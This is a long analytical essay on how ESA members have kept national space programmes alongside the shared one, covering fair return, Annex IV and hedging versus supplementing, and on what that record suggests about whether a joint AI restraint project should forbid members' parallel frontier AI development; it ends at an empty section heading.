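# National space programmes alongside ESA membership, and whether a shared AI project should forbid parallel national development

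## ESA, the national space agencies and the question for AI

The European Space Agency (ESA) is an intergovernmental organisation through which 23 European states jointly fund and run space missions. It develops scientific probes, satellites for Earth observation, navigation and telecommunications, and the Ariane and Vega rockets, mostly through contracts with European companies. ESA is not part of the European Union (EU), and Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom belong to ESA but not to the EU. Germany, France and Italy are ESA's largest funders. Together they pledged more than half of the money for 2026–2028, according to figures in the French Foreign Ministry's *France, a major player in European space policy* (2026). All three also have their own space agencies, which plan missions, pay for satellites and make agreements with outside partners such as NASA.

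Some researchers who want governments to develop advanced AI together, in some cases to slow it down, have looked to shared space programmes for a model. A *pool* is a shared programme that several states fund and govern together. A *national programme* is space work that one state funds and directs outside the pool, alone or with partners it has chosen. ESA and its members have run the two side by side for half a century, so there is a long record of what states do with their own programmes after joining a shared one.

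### From two organisations to one

The idea of a European space organisation came from scientists. In 1958 the physicists Pierre Auger of France and Edoardo Amaldi of Italy recommended a joint body for space research, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. According to ESA's *History of Europe in space*, European scientists had concluded that purely national projects could not compete with those of the United States and the Soviet Union.

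Governments set up two separate space bodies in 1962. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom formed the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) to build a heavy rocket called Europa. The same six, with Denmark, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, formed the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), mainly for scientific satellites. ESRO did well and first launched a satellite successfully in 1968. ELDO ran into technical problems, cost overruns and political disputes, and its members wound it down by 1974. According to ESA's *History* (2011), the merger that created ESA in 1975 widened the remit to include operational systems such as telecommunications satellites.

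ESA's founding treaty is the *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1975). Governments signed it on 30 May 1975, and it came into force on 30 October 1980, when France, the last of the ten states whose ratification the treaty required, deposited its papers. The preamble rests the case for pooling on cost: the resources that space requires "lie beyond the means of any single European country". (The treaty also has clauses on folding national programmes into the European one, which matter a good deal to the argument for absorption.)

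### What members must fund and what they may decline

Each member has one vote in the ESA Council, however much it pays. The amount depends on which of two kinds of work the money funds.

Every ESA member must fund the *mandatory activities*, which include the science programme, basic technology research and ESA's shared running costs. The Council sets each member's share by national income, up to a maximum of 25%. The total for each five-year period needs a unanimous vote, so any member can block an increase. ESA says mandatory activities account for about 20% of its members' contributions.

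The other 80% or so goes to *optional programmes* in rockets, Earth observation, telecommunications and human spaceflight. Under the Convention, the Council first accepts a proposed programme by majority vote, and any member that does not want to take part then has three months to declare itself "not interested". The remaining members draw up a declaration that sets the phases, the budget and each participant's share. Shares are again based on national income by default, but the participants can agree on different ones, and in practice states contribute according to their interest in the project. A state that pays 8% of the mandatory budget must normally fund at least 2% of any optional programme it joins, unless all the other participants agree to less. If costs run more than 20% over the agreed budget, a participant may leave.

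ESA members choose which optional programmes to fund and how much to contribute, and their choices vary widely. At the November 2025 ministerial meeting in Bremen, Germany pledged €885 million to the next period of the exploration programme and Italy €835 million, according to ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025). France, a larger economy than Italy, pledged €342 million, and Romania pledged nothing. For the first phase of a new Earth-observation scheme aimed at security and resilience, Poland pledged €55 million, more than Germany, France and Italy combined, while Sweden and the United Kingdom stayed out. Membership alone therefore commits a state to rather little, and most of its influence over what ESA builds comes from what it volunteers to pay for.

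### Fair return

Money paid into ESA comes back to the payer's own industry under a rule known as *fair return* (ESA also says "geographical return"). A member's companies should receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the member pays. ESA measures this with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = member's share of the value of all contracts ÷ member's share of all contributions

The ideal value is 1. If a member pays 20% of contributions while ESA places €1 billion of contracts, its companies should win about €200 million of work. If they win only €150 million, their share is 15%, and the coefficient is 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75.

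That figure would trigger a correction. The Council holds a formal review every three years, and the Convention requires the lower limit it sets to be at least 0.8. When a member falls below the limit, the Director General, ESA's chief executive, must propose ways to repair the imbalance within a year. If it persists, the next proposals must give the repair priority over ESA's ordinary contracting rules. The actual calculation is more complicated than the example. ESA weights contracts by their technological interest, so advanced development can count for more than routine work of the same price, and it also checks the return for each programme.

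Critics have called for the abolition of fair return. ESA's Director General, Josef Aschbacher, replied that it was "a very fundamental rule" with strong support from the member states, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as "Fundamental"*. Their support is understandable, because fair return lets a finance ministry treat a payment to ESA as spending on domestic industry. That removes one obvious motive for a separate national programme. A state may still want one so that it can choose the mission, control the satellite or get the data first, because fair return only settles where the work takes place.

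### The French, German and Italian agencies

France founded its agency, the Centre National d'Etudes Spatiales (CNES), in 1961, before either of ESA's predecessors existed. CNES plans and carries out French space policy, runs technical centres, operates satellites and represents France at ESA. Three ministries supervise it: economy and finance, higher education and research, and the armed forces. The armed forces ministry's role is a sign that CNES's work extends well beyond science.

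The German case is more confusing, because the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is both a large national research centre and the home of the German Space Agency at DLR. The research centre works on aeronautics, energy, transport, security and digitalisation as well as space. The agency is an office of about 350 people in Bonn that acts for the federal government under a statute which DLR's *Countdown* (2026) translates as the Space Tasks Transfer Act. It plans and implements the national space programme and manages Germany's contributions to ESA. "DLR" may therefore refer to a laboratory that builds an instrument or to the office that decides what Germany will fund.

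Italy founded the Italian Space Agency (ASI) in 1988, thirteen years after it signed the ESA Convention and when ESA was already well established. This suggests that joining a shared programme need not weaken a member's own institutions. ASI coordinates and funds Italy's space work at home and abroad. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, a new law has also made it the national regulator, with powers to authorise space activities, supervise them and impose penalties.

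In all three countries, the agency that runs the national programme also manages the country's participation in ESA, and largely the same people advise on how to divide funding between the two. The national programmes are therefore unlikely to survive simply because nobody has compared them with ESA, but each agency also has an institutional interest in having a programme of its own.

### The routes by which governments spend on space

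ESA is one of several routes open to a European government for space activity. Gleason (2026), writing for the Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit, sorts European space activity into three levels: the EU, intergovernmental organisations and individual states. Splitting the last two levels gives six routes.

| Route | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ESA | Member states, in the ESA Council | Ariane 6 rocket |
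| EU Space Programme | EU institutions, with the EU budget | Galileo navigation satellites |
| Eumetsat, the European weather-satellite organisation | Its own member states | Meteosat satellites |
| National civil programme | One government, usually through its space agency | Italy's IRIDE Earth-observation satellites |
| Bilateral mission | Two states or agencies, outside ESA's programmes | The Franco-German methane satellite MERLIN |
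| Defence | One government, sometimes sharing data with allies | France's planned patrol and surveillance satellites |

ESA (2026) adds up roughly these streams to estimate European public spending on space, which came to €13.5 billion in 2025, 84% of it civil.

These routes often overlap. The EU supplies 23.4% of ESA's 2026 budget (Forrester 2026, *ESA: 2026 Budget rises 7.6%*), largely because it pays ESA to develop EU systems. Gleason cites two series of Sentinel satellites that the EU owns, ESA designed and procured, and Eumetsat operates. National projects can also pass through ESA. IRIDE began as an Italian government initiative and Italian industry builds it, but Forrester lists it among the projects that draw cash from ESA's budget. It is still a national programme in the sense used above, which depends on who funds and directs the work, because a government can hire ESA to manage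 a project while still funding and directing it. A few cases are hard to classify. In 2025 Spain was the only subscriber, at €325 million, to one component of the new Earth-observation scheme. That component is formally an ESA programme but in substance close to a Spanish one.

Defence has stayed more separate from ESA than other space activities have. The Convention commits ESA to "exclusively peaceful purposes", and military satellites have remained mainly national. The Bremen meeting reduced this separation somewhat by giving ESA a mandate to support "non-aggressive defence purposes", which ESA (2025) describes as a historic change.

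### Two questions

The first question is what membership of a pool does to national ambition. There are three views:

- Absorption: the pool should gradually take over national programmes, and those that remain are mostly duplication or unfinished business.
- Supplement: a national programme does things that would be worth doing even if the pool were certain to deliver.
- Hedge: states keep a national programme because the pool might fail, shut them out or serve others first.

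A hedge and a supplement can look identical from outside, since France would keep CNES in either case. Only the hedge would become unnecessary if the pool were perfectly reliable.

The second question concerns *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Suppose several states set up a shared AI project for *restraint*, meaning to deliberately slow or limit the development of frontier AI. Would the project have to forbid *parallel development*, the frontier AI work that a member does outside it? A treaty term that forbids or limits such work is an *exclusivity clause*. ESA has no equivalent, but Intelsat, the international communications-satellite organisation founded in 1964, did restrict its members' separate systems, which is one reason it recurs in proposals for AI.

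The first question bears on the second because the answer indicates how much an exclusivity clause would restrict members. *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suggests that bringing many countries into a joint project removes their incentive to develop frontier AI themselves. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do nearly all the work that people can.) This applies the absorption view to AI, and if it is right, a ban would mostly forbid what members no longer wanted to do. If states in a joint project tend to keep their own programmes, as supplements or hedges, then members of an AI project would probably want to as well, and the clause would make them give up something they valued.

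European states created ESA to do more in space, however, whereas an AI project for restraint is meant to limit what its members do. A French satellite built outside ESA may duplicate an ESA satellite and waste money, but it does not undo ESA's work, and it often adds to what Europe can do. If the members of an AI project agree not to train a certain kind of model and one of them trains it anyway, the limit has failed for all of them, however well the shared project runs. ESA's record is therefore decent evidence of what states want to keep when they join a shared programme, but much weaker evidence that an AI project could safely let them keep it.

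Proposals for international cooperation on AI differ in how much they aim to restrain development. The *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) urges countries outside the United States and China to pool talent, data and computing so that they can keep up with the frontier, a purpose much closer to ESA's than restraint is. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead seeks to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) falls between them. Its project would build AGI, with larger training runs than would otherwise happen, and its members would ban frontier training everywhere else, partly so that the project could slow down or pause at dangerous moments. A shared project can therefore aim to advance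 AI and still depend on its members building nothing comparable on their own.

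## The case for absorbing national programmes into ESA

The first argument for absorption is that it saves countries from paying separately to develop similar satellites. Design and testing cost a great deal however many copies a country builds. Suppose they cost €300 million, and each finished satellite costs another €100 million. Two national programmes that each build one satellite would spend €800 million in total. If one satellite can serve both countries, a joint programme would spend €400 million, leaving €400 million for another mission.

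In the early 1970s, Britain was developing a national maritime satellite called GTS while ESRO studied one with similar objectives, called Marots. *A History of the European Space Agency* (Krige and Russo, 2000) recounts that Michael Heseltine, the British minister responsible for space, was disturbed to find both under way and set out to rationalise the spending. According to Hansard (1973), the official parliamentary record, the Labour MP Tam Dalyell told the House of Commons in July 1973 that Europe already spent at least a sixth as much on space as the United States, and he doubted that it got a sixtieth of the results. The sixtieth was a rhetorical guess, but Cranley Onslow, the junior minister who replied, agreed that Europe had received poor value for its money.

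ELDO's failures also support absorption, because they suggest that national control can damage even the work that states have agreed to share. ELDO's founders insisted that national agencies place the contracts with their own industries, which left its central staff with little technical authority. After the Europa II rocket broke up in flight in November 1971, a review commission found that the wiring between two sections of the third stage violated basic rules for separating signals from power supply. Different firms had built the two sections, and nobody had taken responsibility for the connection between them.

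The arguments from cost and duplication apply to different projects, though, because a project that no single state can afford has no national versions to duplicate or absorb. Europe's most expensive projects therefore needed pooled funding regardless of the case for absorbing national programmes. For cheaper projects, that case depends on how much duplication wastes and whether a state gains anything from its own version that a shared one would not provide.

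### How integration became an aim

When European governments planned ESRO in 1961–62, they fixed its budget for eight years, and scientists argued against administrators who wanted a larger one. According to an ESA history study, this was because both governments and scientists initially wanted robust national programmes alongside the European one.

By 1970 some ministers saw parallel programmes as a danger. Théo Lefèvre of Belgium presided over the European Space Conference, the ministerial forum that oversaw the future of ESRO and ELDO. In July he warned that national and bilateral projects would replace joint ones if governments could not settle their differences, and that this would weaken Europe. In November 1972 Heseltine proposed forming a single agency from ESRO and ELDO and gradually phasing out national programmes. He suggested that Britain would move all its space spending into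 the new agency. The conference adopted integration as an aim on 20 December. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which had first proposed a European space agency in 1960, welcomed the decision.

Heseltine's condition was that members should be free to choose how much they paid towards each programme. Onslow put both ideas to the Commons in July 1973. Britain wanted "an essentially à la carte approach" to funding and a procedure for bringing national activities under ESA's co-ordination, to avoid duplication and spread the costs and benefits of national projects more fairly. That procedure is recognisable in what became Annex IV of the Convention.

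The two ideas are hard to reconcile. If members can decline any large programme, a state that gives up its national budget has no assurance that the others will pay for what it wants. Letting members choose which large programmes to fund made the new agency acceptable to governments with different priorities, but it also gave each of them a reason to keep some money for national programmes.

France resisted integration selectively. In the 1971 negotiations over ESRO's future, the chairman of ESRO's Council proposed spending about 15 million accounting units (a European unit of account) a year on basic activities and common costs, with more than half going to technology research. The French thought that states could develop space technology entirely in their national programmes, and they forced the total down to 10 million, with only about 4 million for technology. Sweden's delegates protested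 vigorously that a small country without a major national programme could acquire the skills for future projects only through the shared one. The disagreement is a fair guide to who gains from absorption. A country with a small programme gives up little and gains access to much more, whereas France would have had to share an advantage it already held.

Some in Britain also had doubts. Dalyell feared a swollen bureaucracy and saw no sign that British industry would benefit from an integrated agency. Michael McNair-Wilson, a Conservative who supported the plan, still thought it "a fairly tall order" for members to commit their entire civil space budgets. He also asked whether a central agency that told countries what to specialise in would leave their companies unable to compete for contracts outside Europe. The companies he had spoken to saw no harm in telling the agency about national projects,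 but they wanted a transition period in which national work wound down as European work started up.

GTS became the first test of British sincerity. Heseltine initially wanted to "Europeanise" it by keeping the British satellite and inviting other countries to help pay for it, in return for up to 25% of the work. Other governments objected that this left their industries too little to do, and that GTS repeated some of the technology in an ESRO satellite already under development. The project was close to full development by then, so little work was left to share. Britain gave way and backed Marots, in a bargain that also had it put a small sum into the French-led launcher and France put money into Marots. In October 1973 Heseltine told the Commons that Britain would not proceed with GTS, because all the countries negotiating for ESA intended to harmonise their programmes (Hansard, 1973).

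### What the Convention says about national programmes

The ministers' aim went into the ESA Convention almost unchanged. The preamble, in ESA's 2005 edition, refers to their decision to integrate national programmes into a European one "as far and as fast as reasonably possible". Article II(c) makes it part of ESA's purpose to co-ordinate the European and national programmes and to integrate the national ones "progressively and as completely as possible", in particular for applications satellites, which provide practical services such as communications or weather data.

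The strong language of Article II supports the absorption view as a reading of what the founders intended. But the article lists the agency's purposes, and does not by itself oblige France or Germany to hand anything over. Members' duties appear in three other places and are milder.

- Under Article V(3), members must tell ESA "in good time" about projects for new space programmes. ESA then arranges consultations, carries out any evaluation it thinks necessary and drafts rules on co-ordination for the Council to adopt.
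- Under Article VI(2), members and ESA must try to make the best use of the facilities they already have. They may not set up new ones without first examining whether existing ones would do. A government that examines the question and decides to build has complied.
- Annex IV, headed "Internationalisation of National Programmes", sets out what a member must do with a new project of its own.

As part of ESA's mandatory activities, its staff must also collect information, draw attention to gaps and duplication, and advise on how to harmonise national and international programmes. The Council can make recommendations to members on these matters by a two-thirds majority, but these are not binding.

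### One satellite under Annex IV

The main objective of Annex IV is that each member should open any new civil space project to the others within ESA's framework, whether it planned the project alone or with another member. Suppose Italy wants a €400 million civil radar satellite to measure soil moisture and has finished its feasibility study. The procedure would run as follows.

1. **Notice.** Italy notifies ESA's Director General before the start of phase B, the project definition phase. Engineers settle the design in this phase, and after it the work becomes much harder to divide, as Britain had found with GTS.
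2. **Offer of work.** Italy makes a proposal early enough, and with enough in it, for other members to take on "a significant share of the work". It offers €120 million of work on the solar panels, radio system and ground stations. It wants to keep the radar for an Italian company, so it must tell ESA about this condition early on.
3. **Management.** Italy explains that its own agency will manage the project, and gives its reasons.
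4. **Replies.** Spain offers €70 million and asks to build the panels and the radio system. Belgium offers €50 million but wants part of the radar. Italy must use its "best endeavours" to accommodate all reasonable responses, which means that it must genuinely try but need not succeed. It accepts Spain's offer. It turns Belgium down, because splitting the radar would delay the launch by a year.
5. **Formal proposal.** Italy and Spain decide to carry out the project as an optional programme, so Italy submits it to the ESA Council. Once the Council has accepted it, the participants' declaration records €330 million from Italy and €70 million from Spain.

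If Spain had not replied either, Italy could still have brought the satellite to ESA, because the annex does not exclude a project solely for failing to attract partners.

Italy still gets the satellite it wanted, pays more than four-fifths of the cost and keeps the most valuable work. The largest change is in ownership. Under the Convention, ESA owns what an optional programme produces, on behalf of the participants, and the Council decides on any transfer. Spanish engineers have joined the project, and Spain has no reason to build its own soil-moisture satellite. The annex could therefore have prevented a good deal of duplication while leaving the initiative with national governments, a smaller change than the phasing out that Heseltine had proposed.

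### The exits

Italy could also have kept the satellite entirely national without breaking the treaty. The easiest way would have been to refuse the other members' terms. The duty to accommodate them applies only if the parties agree, within the project's schedule, on the cost and on how to share the cost and the work. If Italy had negotiated in good faith and the talks had failed, it could have gone ahead alone. Because Italy set the schedule, it would have had some influence over whether they failed.

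Annex IV covers only civil projects, so a defence ministry that orders a radar satellite does not have to notify ESA. The annex has no test for whether a satellite with both civil and military users counts as civil. Article III, on information, lets a member withhold information it obtained outside ESA if disclosing it would conflict with the member's security or its agreements with third parties.

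A member can also avoid the stricter rules by partnering with a non-member, because a looser article then applies. If Italy builds the satellite with NASA, it must use its best endeavours to see that the project does not prejudice ESA's scientific, economic or industrial objectives. It must also inform ESA, but only "in so far as" it judges that doing so would not harm the project. Italy, which has an interest in secrecy, therefore decides whether secrecy is justified. It has to discuss wider participation with the other members only after it has told ESA.

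ESA could in principle have tightened these arrangements through the co-ordination rules that Article V(3) provides for. But those rules need a unanimous vote of all members, so the state with the largest national programme can veto any rule that would restrict it. By contrast, a simple majority of members is enough to accept an optional programme that costs billions.

No clause in the Convention forbids national projects, and several provisions assume that they will continue. ESA must lend its facilities to members for their own programmes, at their expense, when this does not harm its own work. The Council can decide, by a two-thirds vote, that ESA will help with a project that one or more members undertake outside its programmes. A member that helped to fund an ESA development can ask for the resulting products for its own purposes. A government could therefore use ESA's shared resources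 to make its national programme cheaper.

Enforcement is also weak. The Council can end the membership of a state that fails to meet its obligations, but it seems unlikely to expel one of its largest funders over a late notice or a half-hearted negotiation.

### What became of the procedure

In 1995, twenty years after the ESA Convention was signed, the agency's Legal Adviser, Lafferranderie, judged that integration had largely stalled. *The European Space Agency*, his personal assessment, lists "Europeanisation" among the aims that had proved over-ambitious, and that members had perhaps misunderstood and not pursued diligently enough. The Convention's drafters had also left open how the national and European programmes should divide the work, and which facilities should have priority. The Europeanised projects that Lafferranderie names, Meteosat and Ariane, both began before the Convention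 existed, and he gives no example of a later project that went through the Annex IV procedure. Governments may well have sent notices to the Director General, but if the procedure had redirected major national projects, a review of the Convention's first two decades by ESA's chief lawyer would probably have mentioned them.

Some work also moved the other way, from ESA to its members. Lafferranderie describes members who paid for their share of an ESA programme with hardware built at home, which reduced ESA's role in running it. ESA also delegated tasks to national agencies and used national facilities in place of its own, until some delegations complained that the agency was being dismantled. In the same decade, the assembly of the Western European Union (WEU), a defence organisation, was still asking governments to consider the need for a co-ordinated strategy among ESA, the national space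 institutes and other bodies.

The official language had softened by 2016. Ferrazzani (2016), in *The European Space Agency as a European Institution*, calls ESA an "integrator of national programmes", but also describes regional, national and European space activity as "parallel and legitimate". Ferrazzani argues that this variety can be a strength if the bodies co-ordinate their plans, and reports good results from the "first steps" in co-ordinating national strategies. The treaty that governments had signed forty-one years earlier was supposed to merge the programmes themselves. An advocate of absorption can fairly reply that governments never properly tried integration. But any member could have pressed for stronger rules in those four decades, and the members with large programmes had little reason to agree to them.

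### What ESA did absorb

Some national projects did become joint European ones, mostly because governments made deals over them. Meteosat began as a French weather satellite that CNES was designing with NASA. In 1971 nine states agreed to fund a European weather satellite, and France persuaded them to adopt its design. France also wanted the project team to be based at the CNES centre in Toulouse, with half its staff from the national project. Marots replaced Britain's GTS and won the support of eight ESRO members and Norway, according to an ESA history study, but Britain took on 56% of the cost in the 1973 agreement. In both cases a government gave up exclusive control of a project in return for partners' money towards something it already wanted. This removed duplication, as supporters of absorption would expect, but neither government had to give up its national aims.

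Absorption went further in science. In the 1960s and 1970s Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain all launched scientific satellites under national programmes, usually on American rockets. Britain's Ariel series ended with its sixth satellite in 1979, and most of Europe's large astronomy and planetary missions since then have been ESA's. National observatories such as Germany's ROSAT (1990) and Italy's BeppoSAX (1996) became exceptions, and both had foreign partners. Because payments to ESA's science programme are compulsory, a finance ministry has paid for a share of ESA's missions before anyone proposes a national one. Compulsory funding is probably not the whole explanation, because space telescopes also became very expensive and offer governments less military or commercial advantage than communications or radar satellites do. Even in science the absorption is incomplete,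 since national authorities still develop the scientific instruments that fly on ESA's spacecraft.

Astronauts are the clearest case of a merger. France, Germany and Italy each had their own astronauts, and ESA had a separate team. In 1998 the ESA Council decided to combine them in a single European Astronaut Corps, and the national astronauts transferred over the next few years. But Italy also had its own agreement with NASA, under which it supplied cargo modules for the International Space Station and received flights for Italian astronauts. It kept using those flights after its astronauts had joined ESA.

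At least one facility moved from European to national control. ESRO had built Esrange, a range for launching research rockets, in northern Sweden. When ESRO's members cut its budget in 1971, they arranged for Sweden to take over the range from July 1972. Months after that handover, the same governments adopted the aim of merging their national programmes. Britain, which had gone furthest in proposing the merger, also drew back from it in part. In 1973 Onslow had rejected calls for a British space agency, arguing that a European one should come first, but in 1985 the government set up the British National Space Centre to co-ordinate the country's own space work.

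## Two explanations of why states kept national programmes

Existing agencies' desire to survive probably explains some of the national work that continued after 1975, but it cannot explain why Britain and Italy set up new national bodies in the 1980s, when they could have left everything to ESA. The supplement and hedge views both explain this better. Governments often give both kinds of reason in the same document, so it helps to define the difference precisely before reading them.

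### Two tests for keeping a programme

Let *c* be what a national programme costs the state, and *v* the value it would produce even if the pool delivered everything it had promised. A government should keep a supplement if

v > c

The pool's reliability does not appear in this test. A hedge pays off only when things go wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the pool fails the state, and *L* the loss the state would then suffer from having nothing of its own. A government should keep a hedge if

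p × L > c

A shared system can work properly and still not give a member state what it needs. If a shared satellite can photograph five places on each pass, and ten members each want pictures of a different place during a crisis, five of them will get none from that pass.

For example, a state might stand to lose €20 billion if it had no secure satellite images when it needed them, while its own system would cost €1.5 billion over ten years. If the pool has a 10% chance of failing it in that time, the expected loss is 0.10 × 20 = €2 billion, and the state should keep its system. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is €1 billion, and the state should drop it. The break-even point is c ÷ L, or 7.5%. Few officials could say confidently whether the risk was 5% or 10%, so two governments could agree on the cost and the potential loss and still make opposite choices.

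The test assumes that the national programme would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only 60%, the benefit at a 10% risk falls to €1.2 billion, and the programme is no longer worth its cost. National space programmes often protect against only part of a loss, because they depend on the same companies and rockets as the shared programme. A French satellite that needs an Ariane rocket gives France no protection if Ariane cannot fly. But a government may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as householders do when they insure against fire.

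### What national work is worth when ESA delivers

Germany's argument for national funding as a supplement to ESA starts with companies. The Federal Government's 2023 space strategy, *Raumfahrtstrategie der Bundesregierung*, calls national funding for key technologies an essential condition for German firms and researchers to compete for a place in European and international projects. The English summary, *New horizons for space travel*, says that national activities secure Germany's "ability to contribute and act as a partner".

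This preparation matters because fair return does not reserve the most interesting work for any particular firm. If ESA plans a satellite with a new kind of laser instrument, a German company that has already tested a prototype with national money can bid to lead the instrument's development. A company without a tested prototype may end up making simpler parts, such as brackets and panels.

The German aerospace industry association BDLI (2025) calls a strong national programme indispensable for starting important new space programmes. Its members would receive much of the money, which is a reason to discount the claim a little. But at least one case fits it. Germany ran a national contest for small rockets before ESA began its European Launcher Challenge, and DLR presents the European scheme as a continuation of the German one with larger rockets.

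National spending that prepares firms for ESA contracts is close to the opposite of hedging, because it is useful only if ESA keeps placing contracts, and it becomes more valuable as the pool becomes more successful. The Deutscher Bundestag's *ESA-Ministerratskonferenz 2019* (2019), a motion by Germany's governing parties on that year's ESA ministerial meeting, called for both a stronger European role in space and an upgraded national programme. An advocate of absorption could object that *v* here measures the value to Germany and not to Europe. If France, Germany and Italy each develop a prototype for the same contract, at least two of them may gain little from the work.

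National agencies also give ministers advice that does not come from ESA. According to a questionnaire on the website of the Assemblée nationale (2026), the lower house of the French parliament, CNES prepared France's position for the Bremen meeting in November 2025 and tried to balance the country's ambitions with the money available. The French Government's *National Space Strategy 2025–2040*, published that month, also drew on CNES's expertise. A ministry that pays ESA hundreds of millions of euros a year needs people who can judge whether a proposed mission is feasible and sensibly priced. Engineers are likely to be better at this if they still build things. That is a good reason for France to keep a capable technical staff and enough projects to occupy it, though a much smaller programme than CNES's might suffice.

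Some national work serves purposes that ESA does not. The French Government describes ESA's compulsory science programme as the foundation of its space-science policy, but also wants national initiatives and cooperation with the United States, Japan and India. Much of this work involves supplying specialised instruments for other agencies' missions. The government also treats space as a tool of diplomacy, and France can offer a foreign government a joint project far more easily through CNES than through an organisation of 23 states. Italy's plans include a research and development programme for Africa. German ministers say that some missions are too large for Germany, and occasionally for Europe, and that Germany therefore needs its own means of joining American or Japanese missions.

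Another explanation is that states wanted visibility. ASI's *Piano Triennale delle Attività 2025-2027* (2025), the Italian agency's three-year plan, includes a programme, A13.01, to develop the technologies that new national missions would need. Its ultimate aim is missions that Italy conceives and carries out independently. ASI's stated reasons are to raise the nation's profile, consolidate its place beside the major space powers, strengthen its skills and credibility, and give its scientists more opportunities for research.

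The other reasons probably explain A13.01 better than the need for a hedge against ESA failing. ASI's introduction to the programme does sound like a hedge, since it says that independent access to space and use of it now have strategic importance. But the mission in preparation, IREOS.0, would use small satellites in low orbit for life-science experiments, which are unlikely to be what Italy would miss first if ESA failed. The other reasons apply to leading a mission as well as to taking part in one. ASI also wants its ESA subscriptions to strengthen Italy's international position, but an ESA mission carries ESA's name, however much Italy has paid towards it.

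### Insurance, and against whom

The same French strategy contains some of the best evidence for the hedge view. Its first principle commits France to guaranteeing autonomy in the design, production, launch and operation of critical space systems "in all circumstances". On military satellites, the French Government warns that its alliances, partnerships and commercial agreements "could be put to the test". The government also worries that France depends heavily on foreign and commercial data to track objects in orbit, which leaves it exposed if alliances shift. Even in science, it wants to explore European or national alternatives for sensitive technologies, because the plans of major partners have become less certain.

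Germany has moved in the same direction. The German Federal Government's *Space Safety and Security Strategy* (2025) aims to secure the country's ability to act in space during peace, crises and "a state of defence". According to the strategy, as quoted in Altagrove's *German space security strategy*, Germany remains committed to IRIS², the EU's planned network of secure communications satellites, and "complements it with national capabilities". This could mean that German satellites will do things IRIS² cannot, or that they will do the same things under German control. Only the second would be a hedge. Germany has some reason to hedge, because SES, a satellite operator that expects to spend €1.8 billion on IRIS², has told investors that it will leave the project if the network does not meet the cost, performance and schedule originally promised.

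Recent events have made governments more worried about dependence. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, ESA suspended its cooperation with Russia on the ExoMars mission, and launches of Russian Soyuz rockets from French Guiana ended early. DLR also cites the effects of Donald Trump's return to office on space cooperation, and concludes that autonomy and resilience have become steadily more important. A paper on U.S. Space Command's website argues that the invasion forced Germany, which had relied on economic interdependence with Russia, to reassess its whole security policy. In *Germany's Space Activity*, Edl and Speck describe the attack as a shock to many German leaders and argue that Germany must adjust its approach to space.

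But Russia and the United States do not belong to ESA. A European government that distrusts either country has a reason to rely less on outsiders, and it can do that through ESA. The French Government mostly wants critical functions under "French or European" control. It accepts that no European state can pay for tomorrow's critical capabilities alone, and is prepared for "a form of mutual dependence among Europeans". On this reasoning, ESA helps protect France from depending on outsiders, and a French government that trusted Washington less might well want to spend more on ESA.

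The strategy does criticise the pool itself. The government says that European programmes suffer from competing initiatives and fragmented management, and that fair return makes industry slower and less competitive. These are reasons to expect delays and high prices, which count towards *p*, but they are much milder concerns than a fear that ESA will collapse or shut France out. The French and German texts are therefore strong evidence of hedging against partners outside Europe, but rather weak evidence of hedging against ESA.

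Each strategy also came from a part of government with particular responsibilities. According to the French Government, the prime minister assigned the French strategy to the SGDSN, the secretariat that co-ordinates defence and national security. Such a body could be expected to address autonomy. The foreign and defence ministries issued the German security strategy. A research ministry might justify some of the same satellites by their scientific results.

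### A fallback as bargaining power

A state that can manage alone may also get better treatment inside a shared programme. Economists call what each side could get without an agreement its *outside option*. In the simplest form of the standard model, from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), each side receives the value of its outside option plus half of what the two gain by cooperating.

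Suppose a joint satellite system would be worth €10 billion to France and Germany together, after costs, and neither could build anything useful alone. They split the value equally and get €5 billion each. Now suppose France could build a national system worth €4 billion to it. Cooperation then adds only €6 billion, which they split equally, so France gets 4 + 3 = €7 billion and Germany gets €3 billion. France gets €2 billion more because it could build a national system, even if it never does.

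But if France would have to abandon the joint project to get its €4 billion, Germany can ignore the threat, because France would do better by accepting €5 billion. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested this in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) by having people bargain over sums of money. An option to walk away made little difference unless it was worth more than the deal on offer, which fits this account better than Nash's formula. Nash's formula fits better when a state can benefit from its fallback while the talks continue. ESA members are often in that position, since they can run national satellites while negotiating over shared ones, so even a modest national programme may give them some leverage.

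Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) applies the same logic to the UN Security Council, arguing that the United States could win concessions there because it could credibly act with its allies outside the Council. Meteosat may be a space example, because France was already developing its own satellite when it bargained over the European one. Germany now seems to want both independence and influence. Breaking Defense's *Germany's first space security strategy aims at independent defensive, offensive capabilities* (2025) describes a plan to increase the country's capacity to act alone and strengthen its role in European and global security policy.

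The difficulty for the hedge view is that a state can also gain influence in ESA by paying more into it. Germany joined 16 of the 22 programmes on offer at Bremen and took or kept the lead in nine of them, according to DLR. As the meeting opened, a deputy in the Assemblée nationale asked a question linking French sovereignty to both the country's own capacity in space and its leading place in Europe, and raised the prospect that Germany and Italy would make very ambitious pledges while France was more cautious. France cannot pledge money at such a meeting that it spends on a national fallback.

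Bargaining power can still be enough to justify an imperfect hedge. At a 10% risk, the national system that prevents only 60% of a €20 billion loss had a benefit of €1.2 billion, less than its cost of €1.5 billion. But if having the system also makes the other members treat the state better, and this cuts the risk to 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.4 × 20 = €0.4 billion, compared with €2 billion if the state had no system. The benefit is then €1.6 billion, which exceeds the cost. The relevant *p* is therefore the risk the state would face *without* its own programme. If a finance ministry cancels the programme because the pool seems reliable, it may be removing one of the reasons the pool is reliable.

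### Hedging without building everything

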